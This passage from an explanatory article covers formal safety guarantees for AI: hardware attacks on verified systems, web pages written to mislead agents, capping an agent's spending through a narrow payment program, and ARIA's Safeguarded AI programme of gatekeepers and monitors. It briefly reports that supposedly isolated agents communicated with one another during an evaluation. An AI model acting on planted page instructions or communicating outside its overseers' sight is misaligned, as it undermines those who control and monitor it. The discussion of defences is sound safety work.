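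Communication protocols come close to this ideal because a standard fixes most of the rules. The exhaustive Bluetooth analysis gave exact results for the protocol, but not for a room full of devices and radio interference. Even verified software depends on hardware that may behave unexpectedly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In one type of attack, a program reads a row of memory cells so often that values in the neighbouring rows change.

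For an agent on the web, there is no fixed set of things its environment can do. A page can contain any text, and some people write pages to mislead agents. The environment can also change in response to the system, as when human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. Other agents are also part of the environment, and assumptions about them can fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation.

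A model could assume that one page in 10,000 contains malicious instructions, but this figure would become meaningless once an attacker targeted the agent. If the model allows any text on any page, the worst case is the most harmful thing the agent has permission to do. The bound is therefore useful only if the permissions are narrow. Suppose the agent can spend money only through a separate program that accepts at most three payments a day, each of at most $50. It can then lose at most $150 a day, whatever the pages contain and however the language model reacts. The coverage premise now has to hold only for the payment program and any other way for money to leave the account. This guarantee is strong, but it doesn't show that the agent buys the right things.

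### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has committed £59 million to develop these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

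The programme has since stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modelling and verification instead.

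According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a second funding round for applications that combine software with physical systems, although existing projects could finish. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the May 2026 plan, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and makes cybersecurity the first application area.

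This brings the programme closer to the systems for which coverage is most plausible. But ARIA attributes the decision to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for secure software, not to doubts about modelling the physical world. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices later. The planned tools include monitors that check observations against the environment model.

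The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an open call for teams that build and verify security-critical software. The active theory projects include one led by Abate on certifying AI agents "in the world" and one led by Calinescu on a general framework for probabilistic models. Ammann leaves open how quickly the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields, and whether that will justify another call for applications in 2027.
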